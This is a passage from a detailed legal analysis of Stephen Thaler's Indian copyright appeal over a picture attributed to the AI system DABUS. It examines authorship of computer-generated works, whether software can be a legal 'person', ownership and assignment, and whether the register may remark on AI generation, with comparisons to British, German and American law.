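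None of this makes DABUS the author. The studio had two human candidates, but this picture has only one. If Kaurav adopts a test of initiation, Thaler is the author. If he adopts a strict test of creative control and finds that Thaler had none, the natural result is that nobody satisfies the clause, since DABUS would still have to be a "person". Thaler would then have proved Pandit wrong about him but be worse off, because he could no longer make the correction that Pandit offered. His lawyers have to use their challenge to the finding at paragraph 107 to show that he is not the author, without leading Kaurav to conclude that the picture has no author.

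### The 1994 amendment

Thaler relies on Parliament's purpose, so the origin of the clause matters. India's Parliament added it through the *Copyright (Amendment) Act, 1994*, dated 9 June 1994 and listed as Act 38 of that year in India Code's list of amendments. The words on computer-generated works were one of several changes the Act made to the definitions in section 2.

In Pandit's record, neither Thaler nor Hariharan quotes anything a minister or member said about the clause in 1994, and both infer its purpose from its words. Thaler's purposive argument therefore has rather little support. The text shows that Parliament wanted computer-generated works to have an author, and that it described this author as a person who causes the work to be created. It doesn't indicate that anyone considered software that acts without instructions, either to include it or to exclude it.

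Thaler did cite a statement that a commerce minister made to the upper house on 9 February 2024. The minister said that the existing law was "well-equipped to protect" AI-generated works and that the government had no plan to change it. Thaler called this an official interpretation and argued that it should carry persuasive weight. Pandit answered, at paragraphs 131 to 135, that the minister had said only that such works could be protected, which section 2(d)(vi) already achieves by naming as author the person who causes them to be created. Pandit is right. The minister's statement came thirty years after the clause, concerned protection rather than authorship, and referred to works "created by legal persons", which does not help Thaler.

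### The British clause

Britain adopted a similar rule six years before India, in section 9(3) of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Under that section, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever undertakes the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The UK Government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*, published in March 2026, lists India among the few countries with similar protection, along with New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore.

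The two clauses differ in ways that would make Thaler's case harder to argue in Britain. The British Act defines a "computer-generated" work as one generated by a computer "in circumstances such that there is no human author", and says that the author "shall be taken to be" the person who made the arrangements. That wording openly creates a fiction, so nobody has to suppose that the arranger composed anything, which partly answers Thaler's complaint about credit. The Indian clause has neither the definition nor the fiction. "Arrangements" also refers fairly clearly to preparation, whereas "causes" could arguably refer to the last step.

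Pandit does not mention section 9(3), although his phrase "proximate and material arrangements" at paragraph 127 sounds similar. He also omits the main English decision on it, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), which would have been more relevant than either of his American cases.

Nova made an arcade pool game called Pocket Money, in which players aimed an on-screen cue with a rotary knob. It accused two rivals of copying the game. A Mr Jones had drawn the table, cue and balls and written the program that combined these images into new frames during play. In the judgment, published by The National Archives, the judge held that each frame was an artistic work. Even if the program had created a frame, Jones was its author under section 9(3), because he had devised the appearance of the elements and the rules by which the program assembled them. The player was not an author, although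 turning the knob changed what appeared. The judge said "all he has done is to play the game", without contributing any artistic skill or making any of the necessary arrangements.

This helps Pandit on the main issue, because authorship did not depend on being close to the output. Jones was still the author, although he was as far removed from the output as Thaler, with both the program and the player between him and any given frame.

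The judgment gives less support to the idea that whoever initiates the process is the author. A player started the process that produced the frames by choosing to play, yet the judge did not treat the player as their author. Jones also had a closer connection with the frames than Thaler had with his picture. Jones had drawn the cue and the balls, and the program positioned them according to his rules. Thaler supplied photographs, but says that neither the elements of the picture nor their arrangement came from him.

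Kaurav should not rely too heavily on the case, because it does not bind an Indian court and its passage on section 9(3) is short. Nova's loss was also based on a different issue. The Court of Appeal upheld it in 2007 because copyright does not protect the general ideas behind a game, the legal news service Out-Law reported.

In its March report, the UK Government proposed removing the British clause unless evidence of its value emerges. It had found minimal evidence that anyone used the protection, and 78% of those who answered the question in its online survey opposed keeping it. It also described an apparent contradiction in the law. Section 9(3) applies only where there is no human author, but it covers only original works, and British courts now take originality to mean the author's own intellectual creation. The government thought a court would still try to give the clause some effect,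 because Parliament had plainly meant it to have one. *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, a note from the law firm RPC in the summer of 2026, still gave repeal as the preferred option.

No date has been set for the proposal. In a letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), the committee chair Caroline Dinenage told Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take. She also asked him which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, because that was unclear. Her letter does not mention computer-generated works.

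The history of the British clause helps in choosing between initiation and control, though repealing that clause would not change the Indian Act. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025), an article based on archival research, traces the clause to lobbyists who feared that the older British law protected computer output only if a human author directly controlled its conception and execution, and who wanted the remaining output protected too. According to the government's report, the minister responsible, Lord Young, said the aim was to let people invest "with confidence" in future AI systems. The 1988 clause was therefore meant for works over which nobody had that sort of control.

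Pandit's order doesn't show that the Indian Parliament had the same concern when it passed a similar clause in 1994, though that seems likely. If it did, requiring the creative control that Pandit mentions at paragraph 127 would exclude many of the works that section 2(d)(vi) was meant to cover. The British government's plan would keep copyright for works that show a person's creativity and end it for those that a computer generates alone. An Indian court that required creative control would reach much the same result without any repeal.

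## Can software be a "person" under the Copyright Act?

Even if Kaurav disagrees with Pandit about who caused the picture, Thaler still needs DABUS to be a "person". Pandit called this question academic, but paragraph 189 of his formal findings puts it ahead of causation, saying that DABUS cannot be the author because it is "not a natural or juristic person recognised in law". Thyagarajan quoted that sentence when reporting the appeal, and Kaurav will probably have to address it.

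### Three arguments from the text

The Copyright Act does not define "person". Thaler therefore starts with the General Clauses Act, 1897, which supplies default meanings for words in India's central statutes. It says that "person" includes "any company or association or body of individuals, whether incorporated or not". The word "includes" leaves the list open, so Thaler argues that nothing limits "person" in section 2(d)(vi) to human beings.

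His second argument is that Indian law already accepts authors that are not human. Under section 2(d)(v) the author of a film is its producer, section 2(uu) defines a producer as a "person", and film producers are often companies. Thaler also cites the Copyright Office's practice manual to show that the Office accepts non-human authors.

Thaler's third argument connects the other two. In *Raghubans Narain Singh v. Uttar Pradesh Government*, a land acquisition case reported in 1967, the Supreme Court of India applied the rule that a word ordinarily keeps one meaning throughout a statute. If "person" covers a company in the film clause, Thaler says, it cannot mean only a human being two lines later. Thyagarajan reported that Thaler makes a similar argument about inventors in his patent appeal.

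Together these arguments establish that "person" can mean something other than a human being, but not that it can mean software. The General Clauses Act's list is open but still has limits, and everything on it is a group of people or an entity that people have formed. Thaler told Pandit that the definition could cover "artificial and juristic persons", which helps him only if DABUS is one of those.

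### Pandit's reply

Pandit answers the film and same-word arguments in paragraphs 115 to 128 of the Indian Copyright Office's order. He does not answer the General Clauses Act argument, so the Registrar's lawyers will have to answer it on appeal.

He says that Parliament made the producer the author of a film because many people contribute to it, and the producer runs the project, raises the money and hires the crew. Those reasons do not apply to computer-generated works. In any case, a company that produces films was already a legal person before it produced any, so section 2(d)(v) did not make it one.

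He accepts the same-word rule and uses it against Thaler. If "person" has one meaning throughout the Act, he says at paragraph 125, it must be the same "legal meaning and not merely the same grammatical meaning". Wherever the word appears, it refers to somebody who can own property, make contracts, assign rights, sue and bear liabilities. That includes a company but not DABUS, which can do none of these things.

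This is the order's strongest passage on personality, though Pandit could have taken the argument further. A "person" who copies a work without a licence infringes copyright under section 51, and one who does so knowingly can go to prison under section 63. If "person" is read consistently and DABUS is a person who can be an author, the police can also charge DABUS. Thaler could reply that the context is different in the criminal provisions, but he would then be giving up the rule he relied on.

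Pandit's other point, that each clause of section 2(d) is self-contained, is weaker, and he did not need it. It is hard to reconcile with his acceptance four paragraphs later that "person" means the same thing in every clause.

### How an idol became a person

Thaler at first compared DABUS to a company "or even a deity", in Pandit's words. The comparison to a deity is relevant in India because courts there have treated Hindu idols as legal persons for more than a century.

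Indian law treats a temple deity as a legal person so that it can own property. A worshipper who gives land to a temple usually means to give it to the deity, and without a separate legal owner, the priest or manager might treat the land as his own. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v. Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), members of a Calcutta family disputed whether one of them could move the family idol to his own house during his turn of worship. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for India, held that the idol was a juristic entity that could sue and be sued. It sent the case back so that a disinterested "next friend", someone who conducts a case for a party unable to do so, could represent the idol separately from the relatives.

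Two later Supreme Court decisions are closer to what Thaler wants. In *Yogendra Nath Naskar v. Commissioner of Income-Tax* (1969), the court held that a deity was an "individual" for income tax purposes, although that word suggests a human being even more strongly than "person" does. *Shiromani Gurudwara Prabandhak Committee v. Som Nath Dass* (2000) concerned official land records that named the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture, as owner. Objectors said the entry was worthless because a book could not own land. The court held that the scripture, once installed in a gurdwara, was a juristic person.

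However, in the Ayodhya case, *M. Siddiq v. Mahant Suresh Das* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted the deity Ram as a juristic person but refused to give the same status to the land that worshippers believe to be his birthplace. The court saw no need to make the land a person, which would have defeated every rival claim to it.

Pandit deals with deities briefly, at paragraphs 136 and 137, without naming any of these cases. He says a next friend or a shebait (the manager of a deity's property) does not create legal personality. A child sues through a guardian because the child already has rights, and a company acts through directors because the law has already incorporated it. Thaler therefore cannot make DABUS a person by offering to speak for it. This is right, because otherwise anyone could make any object a legal person by appearing in court on its behalf.

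Pandit's objection that DABUS has "no statutory recognition" is weaker, because idols had none either when judges first recognised them as legal persons. A Registrar plainly cannot create a new kind of legal person while processing an application, but a High Court has more room to do so. Pandit therefore overstates his case at paragraph 189 when he says that personhood for AI is "strictly reserved for Parliament".

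The better objection is that the reason for treating idols as legal persons doesn't apply to DABUS. Judges personified the idol so that property given to it would have an owner other than the people looking after it. Nobody has given DABUS anything, and Thaler wants to own the copyright himself. If the court did treat DABUS like an idol, the copyright might belong to DABUS, with Thaler merely managing it on the system's behalf.

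### An author "for attribution"

Thaler gave up the claim that DABUS is a legal person. In June the Office had asked him how DABUS could own, enforce and assign copyright, and which legal principle, if any, made every machine that generates output a juristic person. According to paragraph 115, he accepted during the proceedings that he was not asking the Office to recognise DABUS as a juristic person, and that DABUS cannot own property, enforce rights, assign copyright or bear legal obligations.

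A party's concession on a pure point of law does not ordinarily bind an Indian court, so Thaler could try to withdraw his. But he would then need a new reason for recognising DABUS.

Thaler's remaining request is narrower. He wants DABUS named as author only "for the limited purpose of accurately recording the provenance of the work". Pandit replied that nothing in the Act lets a machine be the author while someone else takes the legal consequences of authorship.

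It is easy to overstate that reply, because plenty of authors own no copyright, such as an employee whose employer is the first owner under section 17(c). American history has a more striking example, which reached the Delhi High Court in March 2026 in a dispute over a song whose music came from the AI tool Suno. In that case, the Delhi High Court's *Tarun Chaudhary & Anr. versus Kuldeep Meena & Ors* (2026), Justice Gedela quoted a passage from the American appeal ruling on Thaler's picture. The American judges noted that married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that had copyright, although the law barred the women from owning it. (Gedela thought that section 2(d)(vi) appeared to apply to the song, but left open whether the song had copyright at all.)

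So the Act could have room for an author who does not own the copyright, but it does not follow that it has room for one who cannot hold any rights. The employee can make a contract with the employer that changes who owns the picture. The married woman was a human being whose legal disability came from her marriage and could end with it. DABUS, unlike either of them, has no legal capacity that could be limited or restored.

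Thaler's best textual support is the opening of section 2, which allows the context to override a definition. He could argue that "author" means DABUS in the register and Thaler wherever the Act requires someone with rights. That reading would avoid most of the absurdities, but only by adding Thaler as a second author who fills the author's entire legal role. The entry for DABUS would then only record how the picture was made, which is not the purpose of the definition of "author" in section 2(d).

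### When would the copyright end?

In its letter of 7 May, the Office also argued that the Act's provisions on the length of copyright and on moral rights assume "a human author". Hariharan made the milder argument that they assume an author who can bear legal rights and obligations. Pandit adopted neither version in his findings. The argument is still worth testing because arguments from the structure of a statute appeal to judges, and the answer depends partly on arithmetic.

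Under section 22, copyright expires sixty years after the end of the year in which the author dies. For films, section 26 counts the sixty years from the end of the year of publication.

| Author | Sixty years start on | Copyright ends on |
|---|---|---|
| Thaler, if he dies in 2040 | 1 January 2041 | 31 December 2100 |
| DABUS | No date, as it does not die | No date |
| A company that causes a computer-generated picture | No date, as it does not die | No date |
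| A company that produces a film published in 2016 | 1 January 2017 | 31 December 2076 |

The copyright term is easy to calculate if Thaler is the author. If DABUS is the author, there are several possible answers, all of them bad. Copyright might last forever, which Parliament cannot have intended. Section 22 covers works published within the author's lifetime, so it might not apply to DABUS, which was never alive, and the picture would then have no term. Or a court might treat switching the system off as its death. If Thaler shut DABUS down in 2030, copyright would end at the close of 2090, but each further year he kept it running would add a year to his own monopoly. It is also unclear how restoring the system from a backup would affect the term.

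If the lack of a death date shows that DABUS cannot be an author under section 2(d)(vi), it shows the same about every company (third row). Companies do not die either. They may be wound up, but many outlast any human being, and section 22 does not mention dissolution. Pandit assumes that a company can be an author, since he repeatedly says that the author may be a "natural or juristic person" and at paragraph 107 looks for any company that might have done what Thaler did.

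As the film row shows, the Act accommodates companies as authors of films by giving films a term that does not depend on anyone's death. Parliament set no such term for computer-generated pictures. Britain's 1988 Act protects a computer-generated work for fifty years from the end of the year in which it was made. India adopted a similar authorship rule in 1994 but no matching rule on duration.

That omission may have been an oversight, or Parliament may have assumed that a human being would always cause the computer to create the work. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because it lets section 22 work as written. On that view, a company could not be the author of a computer-generated picture, but it would lose little in practice. The author would be the employee who caused the picture to be created, and the company would usually own the copyright from the start under section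 17(c).

The Registrar's lawyers therefore cannot consistently use section 22 against DABUS and ignore it for a company. If they use it, they must accept that only human beings qualify under section 2(d)(vi), which goes further than Pandit did. Otherwise, they can accept that companies also qualify, treat the missing date as a gap that a court must fill, and rely on legal personality alone.

### The right to be named

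Section 57 gives an author moral rights. The author may claim authorship of the work and object if somebody distorts or mutilates it in a way that would harm the author's honour or reputation. The author keeps these rights even after selling the copyright. In 2005 the Delhi High Court ordered the Indian government to return the remains of a bronze mural to its sculptor, Amar Nath Sehgal, and pay him damages, although the government had commissioned and owned the mural.

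A recent ruling shows that moral rights depend on authorship. In January 2026 Justice Tejas Karia dismissed a suit by Gaurav Garg, who said he had devised the format of the "IPL Awards" while working for Cineyug Films and had been denied credit (Shukla, 2026, *Delhi High Court Rejects Former Cineyug Employee's Claim Over 'IPL Awards' Copyright*). According to BananaIP's *Employment First, IPL Later, Copyright Nowhere*, Karia accepted that moral rights continue independently of copyright but stressed that they belong to an author. Garg had failed to establish that he was an author.

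This is a particular problem for Thaler's fallback. He wants authorship only for attribution, which he treats as if it carried no rights, but attribution is itself a right under the Act, the first one in section 57. If DABUS were the author and a gallery exhibited the picture under another artist's name, DABUS could not complain. Thaler could not complain under section 57 either, because he would not be the author, so nobody could defend the credit he is seeking. As owner, he might still sue over unauthorised copies, but that is a different wrong.

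However, moral rights do not prove that every author must be human. A film company is an author, and section 57 applies to "the author" without excluding companies. A company can have a reputation, although the word "honour" suits it less well. Section 57 supports Hariharan's version of the structural argument better than the Office's.

### Two Delhi judgments about companies

Pandit cites no earlier Delhi High Court decision on whether an author must be human, though there are at least two. Both are by Justice Rajiv Sahai Endlaw, and both go further than Pandit does.

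The first is the Delhi High Court's *Tech Plus Media Private Ltd versus Jyoti Janda & Ors* (2014). Tech Plus published a magazine and a news website about information technology. It accused two former employees of copying its databases on to a pen drive and starting a rival site. The company's lawyer gave several answers when asked what was in the databases, and Endlaw concluded that they were lists of site visitors' email addresses. He dismissed the suit without a trial. At paragraph 20 he wrote that the company was a juristic person and "incapable of being the author of any work in which copyright may exist". It could own copyright only under an agreement with an author, and it had named neither an author nor an agreement.

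Four years later he decided *Navigators Logistics Ltd. v. Kashif Qureshi & Ors* (2018) in the Delhi High Court, in which a freight company sued eight former employees and others over a customer list. Endlaw again found the claim too vague, and at paragraph 34 he held that the plaintiff, being a company, "cannot be the author". He relied on *Rupendra Kashyap v. Jiwan Publishing House*, a decision reported in 1994 about school examination papers. That decision held that a paper's author is the human being who compiles the questions, so the examination board needed contracts with its question-setters before it could claim copyright. Endlaw said that the company had not named an author and that its copyright claim failed "for this reason alone".

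Taken literally, the sentence in *Tech Plus* is wrong, because it covers "any work" and a company that produces a film is the film's author under section 2(d)(v). The defendants' lawyer had cited section 2(d), but Endlaw did not discuss films. He also did not consider section 8 of the Act, which treats a company incorporated in India as domiciled there. In *Navigators* he quoted the rule that an unpublished work has copyright only if its author is an Indian citizen or is domiciled in India. Section 8 makes sense alongside that rule if some authors are companies, but those companies could all be film producers.

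Other judges have been cautious with both decisions. In the Delhi High Court's *Less Than Equals Three Services Pvt. Ltd. vs Paras Mehra & Ors* (2019), a company sued over the source code of its website, and the defendants relied on *Tech Plus* to argue that the suit should not proceed. Justice Prateek Jalan let it continue because the company had identified its founder as the author. The company had also argued that Endlaw's remark was obiter, meaning that it was unnecessary to his decision and so not binding, but Jalan found no need to decide that.

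In *Navigators Logistics Ltd vs Kashif Qureshi & Ors* (2024), two Delhi High Court judges hearing the appeal from *Navigators* agreed with Endlaw that the employees' non-compete clause was void but disagreed that the claim disclosed no case to try. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, reports that they overturned the dismissal. Their disagreement concerned the pleadings, particularly the Skype chats that the company had filed and Endlaw had not examined, rather than whether a company can be an author.

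Kaurav is sitting as a single judge, as Endlaw did, and would ordinarily follow another single judge's decision on the same point or refer the question to a larger bench. But only the reasoning needed for the earlier result binds him, and neither case was about section 2(d)(vi). *Rupendra Kashyap*, on which the second case partly rests, was reported before that clause came into force in May 1995. Kaurav is therefore probably free to decide whether a company can be the author of a computer-generated work.

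That freedom is of little use to Thaler. He might point out that the question-setters were authors because they had compiled the questions, which resembles his argument that authorship should belong to whoever produced the expression. But the same passage requires an author to be a human being. If Kaurav follows Endlaw, even a company with full legal personality is excluded, and software without any has a weaker claim. If he doesn't, Thaler still has to show why a word that covers companies should also cover software, which Thaler accepts has no legal personality.

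## Who owns the picture, and what may the register say about DABUS?

Thaler's form named DABUS as author and himself as owner. Even if Kaurav accepted DABUS as the author, Thaler would still have to show how he came to own its work. Pandit treated this as a separate objection. At paragraph 164 of the Indian Copyright Office's order, he assumed for the sake of argument that DABUS was the author and found that Thaler had still not shown how ownership passed to him.

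### From author to owner

Under section 17, the author is the first owner of the copyright unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions in India Code's text cover work for newspapers and magazines, some commissions, employment, public speeches, and works of governments, public undertakings and certain international organisations. When an exception applies, someone other than the author owns the copyright from the start.

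Section 18 lets an owner assign, or transfer, all or part of the copyright. Under section 19, an assignment is valid only if it is in writing and signed by the person giving up the right or by an authorised agent. The document must identify the work and specify the rights transferred, the duration, the territory and the payment to the author.

Under Rule 70(3) of the Copyright Rules, 2013, an owner who applies for registration must also enclose a no-objection certificate from the author, according to the Indian Copyright Office's *Registration of Copyright*. In July 2023 the Office asked Thaler for this certificate or other proof of his title. He later answered that he needed neither a certificate nor an assignment from DABUS, because the copyright had vested in him directly.

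### Four routes to ownership

The employment rule in section 17(c) does not help Thaler, because it applies only if the author works under a "contract of service or apprenticeship". DABUS has no such contract and could not make one. In its letter of May 2026, the Office had likened Thaler's claim to the American work-made-for-hire doctrine, but Hariharan said the Act has no general rule of that kind based on owning or controlling the tool.

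Thaler relied on the exception for commissions in section 17(b). Pandit quotes section 17 at paragraph 158, but his quotation goes from clause (a) to clause (c) with a row of dots in between, so a reader of the order never sees the clause that Thaler relied on. It has four parts:

- The work must be "a photograph taken, or a painting or portrait drawn", or an engraving or a film.
- Somebody must have made it "for valuable consideration", which usually means payment.
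- It must have been made "at the instance of any person", and that person becomes the first owner.
- The rule gives way to "any agreement to the contrary".

Thaler paraphrased the clause, at paragraph 142, to mean that first ownership can go to the person "at whose instance and for whose benefit" the work is made. The clause doesn't mention benefit, and he leaves out its reference to payment.

This route fails because Thaler paid nobody to make the picture. It might pass as a painting, and he can say that it came about at his instance. He presumably paid to run DABUS, but that is no more a payment to DABUS than buying batteries is a payment to a camera. The words about a contrary agreement also imply two parties who could have made one.

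Thaler invoked only the "principle underlying" clause (b), which is that the author and the first owner can be different from the start. He is right about that, and it weakens Pandit's reasoning in paragraph 170 that DABUS would need the capacity to hold and transfer copyright if it were the author. A portrait painter whose client has paid for the portrait is its author but never holds the copyright, unless they agreed otherwise. But the principle does not give Thaler a new exception, because Parliament listed the situations in which somebody else is the first owner, and his is not among them.

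Pandit says only that Thaler has shown no exception, and never explains why clause (b) fails. Hariharan did at paragraph 148, where she noted that the clause covers only certain kinds of work and requires valuable consideration. Pandit's omission is odd because at paragraph 161 he cites *Indian Performing Right Society v. Eastern India Motion Pictures Association* (Supreme Court, 1977) for the rules on assignment. That case is better known for its treatment of clause (b), under which the court held that a film producer who paid a composer to write music for a film could be the music's first owner. In 2012 Parliament added a proviso protecting authors whose works are used in films. Thaler's lawyers can fairly complain that Pandit left their argument unanswered, but Kaurav could answer it in a sentence by pointing out that the producer had paid the composer.

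An assignment would require DABUS to own the copyright and sign it away, and Thaler accepts that it can do neither. Nor could he sign as its authorised agent, because an agent's authority has to come from somebody capable of giving it. Even if a court overlooked these problems, an assignment that states no period lasts only five years under section 19(5). If DABUS had made such an assignment when Thaler published the picture in 2016, it would have expired in 2021, before he applied in India.

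Thaler's remaining argument is based on ownership of the machine. He says that he conceived, built, trained and owns DABUS, and that nobody else claims the picture. Section 16 allows copyright only under the Act or some other law in force, and no provision of the Act gives it to the owner of equipment. If one did, a person who lent a friend a camera would own the copyright in the friend's photographs. Owning DABUS would probably give Thaler any print of the picture that came out of his own printer, just as the owner of an orchard owns the apples, but copyright is a different kind of property.

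Pandit reached the same result at paragraph 165 without citing section 16. He added at paragraph 168 that he cannot enter inconsistent particulars just because there is no rival claimant.

If Thaler's theory succeeded, then, the picture would have an author that cannot own it, and it would have no owner. Section 51 defines infringement largely as using a work without the owner's licence, so it is hard to see who could grant a licence or sue. The difficulty disappears if Thaler is the author and therefore the first owner. Pandit leaves this possibility open in paragraph 172 by objecting only to the particulars "as presently framed", although Pandit says in paragraph 176, without qualification, that Thaler has failed to establish a basis for ownership.

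### Which names could go in the register?

The Indian Copyright Office's *Statement of Particulars* lists the author in column 7 and the owners, with details of any assignments, in column 11. Pandit refused the combination in the top row of this table and indicated that he would accept Thaler in both columns. The other answers follow from his reasoning.

| Author | Owner | Would the Registrar enter it? |
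|---|---|---|
| DABUS | Thaler | No. DABUS cannot be an author, and nothing connects it to Thaler's title |
| DABUS | DABUS | No. DABUS can be neither author nor owner |
| Thaler and DABUS | Thaler | No. DABUS would still appear as an author |
| Thaler | DABUS | No. DABUS cannot hold copyright |
| Thaler | Thaler | Yes, on a corrected form |
| Thaler | Somebody who bought the copyright from him | Yes, with a valid written assignment and Thaler's no-objection certificate |

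The Office once registered a human being and an AI system together, for "Suryast". *The U.S. Copyright Office's Position on the Copyrightability of Works*, an article by the American law firm Sterne Kessler, treats that registration as a difference between India and the United States. The August order removes most of that difference, and the Office had already questioned the registration.

Pandit defends his approach by pointing to the needs of people who rely on the register. Suppose a hotel chain wants to print the picture in its brochures and finds DABUS listed as author and Thaler as owner. It would ask what makes Thaler the owner. An employer could show an employment contract, and a buyer could show a signed assignment, but Thaler could produce neither. At paragraph 174, Pandit warns that such an entry could expose honest users to competing claims and infringement proceedings.

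The risk of competing claims seems small, because nobody but Thaler has claimed the picture. But the chain might pay Thaler for a licence he had no right to grant. A buyer of the copyright would be worse off, having paid for something the seller might not own.

### Thaler's request for a remark

Thaler had offered to be named as author if the Registrar also recognised DABUS as the picture's generator. He proposed that the Registrar do so in a remark in the register or on the certificate. He said the Office had discretion to add the remark and that it would serve full disclosure.

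Pandit refused, mostly for procedural reasons. He objected that the offer was conditional. He also noted that Thaler had filed no amended Form XIV (the Indian Copyright Office's standard *Application for Registration of Copyright*) and no separate request giving the wording he wanted or its legal basis. Pandit said he did not have to write a remark on Thaler's behalf.

The Indian Copyright Office's *General Instructions* support him on the paperwork. They require the applicant to sign the form and the particulars personally, and an attorney cannot sign instead. An offer that Thaler's lawyers made at a hearing could not replace a form that Thaler had signed.

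Pandit is less convincing about the limits of his own powers. He says at paragraph 187 that he cannot add to or delete from an application on his own initiative. But rule 70(11) allows a Registrar who is not satisfied that the particulars are correct to hold an inquiry and then enter "such particulars of the work" as he or she "considers necessary". On its face, that would let him enter particulars different from those on the form. He had good reason not to use the power to name Thaler as author against Thaler's wishes. But he could still have said whether the remark was permissible, so that Thaler would know whether his condition could ever be met. Because he did not, Thaler would have to file again to find out, even after three hearings.

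Nanda and Subramanian write that Pandit considered and rejected Thaler's request, while BananaIP's *DABUS Can Create, but Can It Author?* stresses what he left open. Both are right, because he rejected the request Thaler had made but said at paragraph 183 that Thaler could apply for an entry that described DABUS "solely as the technological system" behind the picture. He left open whether anyone can make such a request and whether it should succeed, but he ruled out any remark that would give DABUS authorship, ownership or legal personality.

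### The wording that worked in Germany

In Germany, Thaler proposed exact wording for a similar request, and one version succeeded. The German patent office had refused his patent application for a food or drink container with a fractal surface, which named DABUS as the inventor. The dispute ended at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which held in *DABUS* (2024) that an inventor must be a human being. Thaler had also submitted fallback requests, two of which named him as the inventor while mentioning DABUS.

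In one, the official form would name Thaler, and the description of the invention would begin "The present invention was created by an artificial intelligence called DABUS". The court refused this because a reader could not tell whether the sentence described a tool Thaler had used or contradicted the form. It also held that the rules on amending patent applications did not allow the change at that stage.

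In the other, Thaler's name came first, followed by the statement that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The court allowed this wording, which made it clear enough that Thaler was the inventor and DABUS only the means he had used. The extra words were legally irrelevant and easy to separate from his name, and no rule generally prohibited applicants from adding information they thought important.

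The Bundesgerichtshof's *DABUS* (2024) uses the same key verb, "veranlasst", each time, but the English translation published by Thaler's project varies between "prompted", "induced" and "caused". "Caused" is the most useful translation for an Indian reader, because it is close to the wording of section 2(d)(vi) and because Thaler says that nobody typed a prompt into DABUS.

The remark Thaler wanted in India, that DABUS generated the picture, looks more like the version the German court refused. The court's summary of its ruling treats "generated" and "created" alike. But Indian law is more favourable to him here. Section 2(d)(vi) covers computer-generated works and still makes a person their author, so a statement that DABUS generated the picture does not contradict an entry naming Thaler as author, and it indicates which clause made him the author. "Created" would be riskier, because the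 clause defines the author as the person who causes the work "to be created".

The German decision does not bind Kaurav. The German patent office does not generally check whether the applicant has named the right inventor, but under rule 70(10) the Indian Registrar enters particulars only if satisfied that they are correct. The Registrar therefore has more reason than the German office to examine a remark before accepting it.

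Taking Pandit's objections together with the German decision, a sound request would need:

1. A Form XIV and Statement of Particulars, signed by Thaler, with his name as author in column 7 and as owner in column 11.
2. The exact words he wants in column 17, which is headed "Remarks, if any".
3. A legal basis. Section 44 allows the register to contain prescribed particulars, rule 69(2) prescribes those in Form XIII, and Pandit accepts that Form XIII has a remarks column.
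4. Confirmation that Thaler wants registration even if the Registrar refuses the remark.

The remark could read, "The applicant states that he caused DABUS, an artificial intelligence system, to generate this picture." The public would then learn nearly everything Thaler says he wants it to know. But by filing this remark, Thaler would give up his main point on appeal, that DABUS and not he caused the picture to be created, so he has a reason not to file it while the appeal is pending.

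### Should the register mention AI at all?

Pandit called Thaler's concern for transparency "understandable as a matter of policy" but held that it could not override the Act. In his view, the register exists to give certainty about authors, owners and the transfers between them, and should contain what the Act requires rather than whatever an applicant finds informative.

The Office's form is broader than that. It has entries for the language of the work and, for an original artwork, its location and who possesses it. Under the instructions, applicants also use the remarks column to give the name, address and nationality of anyone whose photograph appears on the work. This detail is more than descriptive, because the person may have to consent, but it does not identify an author or an owner. A remark about DABUS would therefore fit among the other entries.

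Nanda and Subramanian favour disclosure. They argue that if the register serves the public, as Pandit says, its completeness matters to people besides the applicant. They also argue that a record of how a work was made will become more valuable as disputes over AI-generated works increase. Thaler's complaint about unearned credit also supports disclosure.

A remark could also help people who want to challenge his title. A publisher accused of copying the picture might argue that, because software composed it, the picture lacks the skill and judgment that *Modak* requires. Without the remark, the publisher might never think to make that argument. How the picture was made and who owns it are therefore less separate questions than Pandit suggests.

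The main danger comes from the evidential weight that section 48 gives the register. A flat statement that DABUS generated the picture autonomously would carry that weight in court, although the only evidence for it is Thaler's own account. He could also cite the certificate in his other cases as official confirmation. Beginning the remark with "The applicant states" would remove most of this problem, because the entry would then be evidence only that he said so.

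The United States has gone further and made disclosure compulsory. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), in force since 16 March 2023, covers works containing AI-generated material. According to the law firm Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Launches New Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2023), applicants must disclose any more than trivial amount of such material and exclude it from their claim. They must also update pending applications and correct the public record where necessary. According to Finnegan, another law firm, an applicant who fails to do so risks cancellation of the registration or a challenge to its validity.

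The American rule has a different purpose from the remark Thaler wants. In a later report, quoted in the TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office*, the American office said that copyright "does not extend to purely AI-generated material". Disclosure there separates the parts of a work that the applicant can claim from those that nobody can. In India, on Pandit's reasoning, the whole picture is protected and Thaler can be its author, so a remark would not reduce his claim. American practice does show the value of transparency, as Nanda and Subramanian say, but it is weak authority for such a remark.

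It does, however, show the weakness of a voluntary remark. An applicant who discloses using an image generator gains little and gives any future opponent an argument, so most would probably leave the remarks column blank. Thaler is unusual in wanting to disclose this publicly. If only people like him do so, the public won't be able to tell from a blank column whether a work came from AI.

Pandit recognised at paragraph 185 that a general practice might need a uniform policy or new forms, and he was right not to create either in a single case. He could still allow Thaler's remark if Thaler asked for it properly, since the column already exists. The government could use its rule-making power to add a question about AI to the form for every applicant. This would probably not require amending the Act, because section 44 lets the register hold "such other particulars as may be prescribed".

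## How much weight do the American rulings on the same picture deserve?

Thaler lost in both American courts that ruled on copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". According to ThePrint, the United States and India are the only countries where he has pursued the copyright claim, so the American rulings are the closest precedents. Pandit does not mention them, though he discusses two other American cases at length. The Registrar's lawyers probably will mention them, and Gedela has already quoted the appeal ruling in the dispute over the Suno song.

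The American rulings do not bind Kaurav. They are good support for the view that software cannot be an author, but they help much less in deciding who the author is, because American law has no clause on computer-generated works and the judges refused to consider whether Thaler himself was the author.

### From the Copyright Office to the Supreme Court

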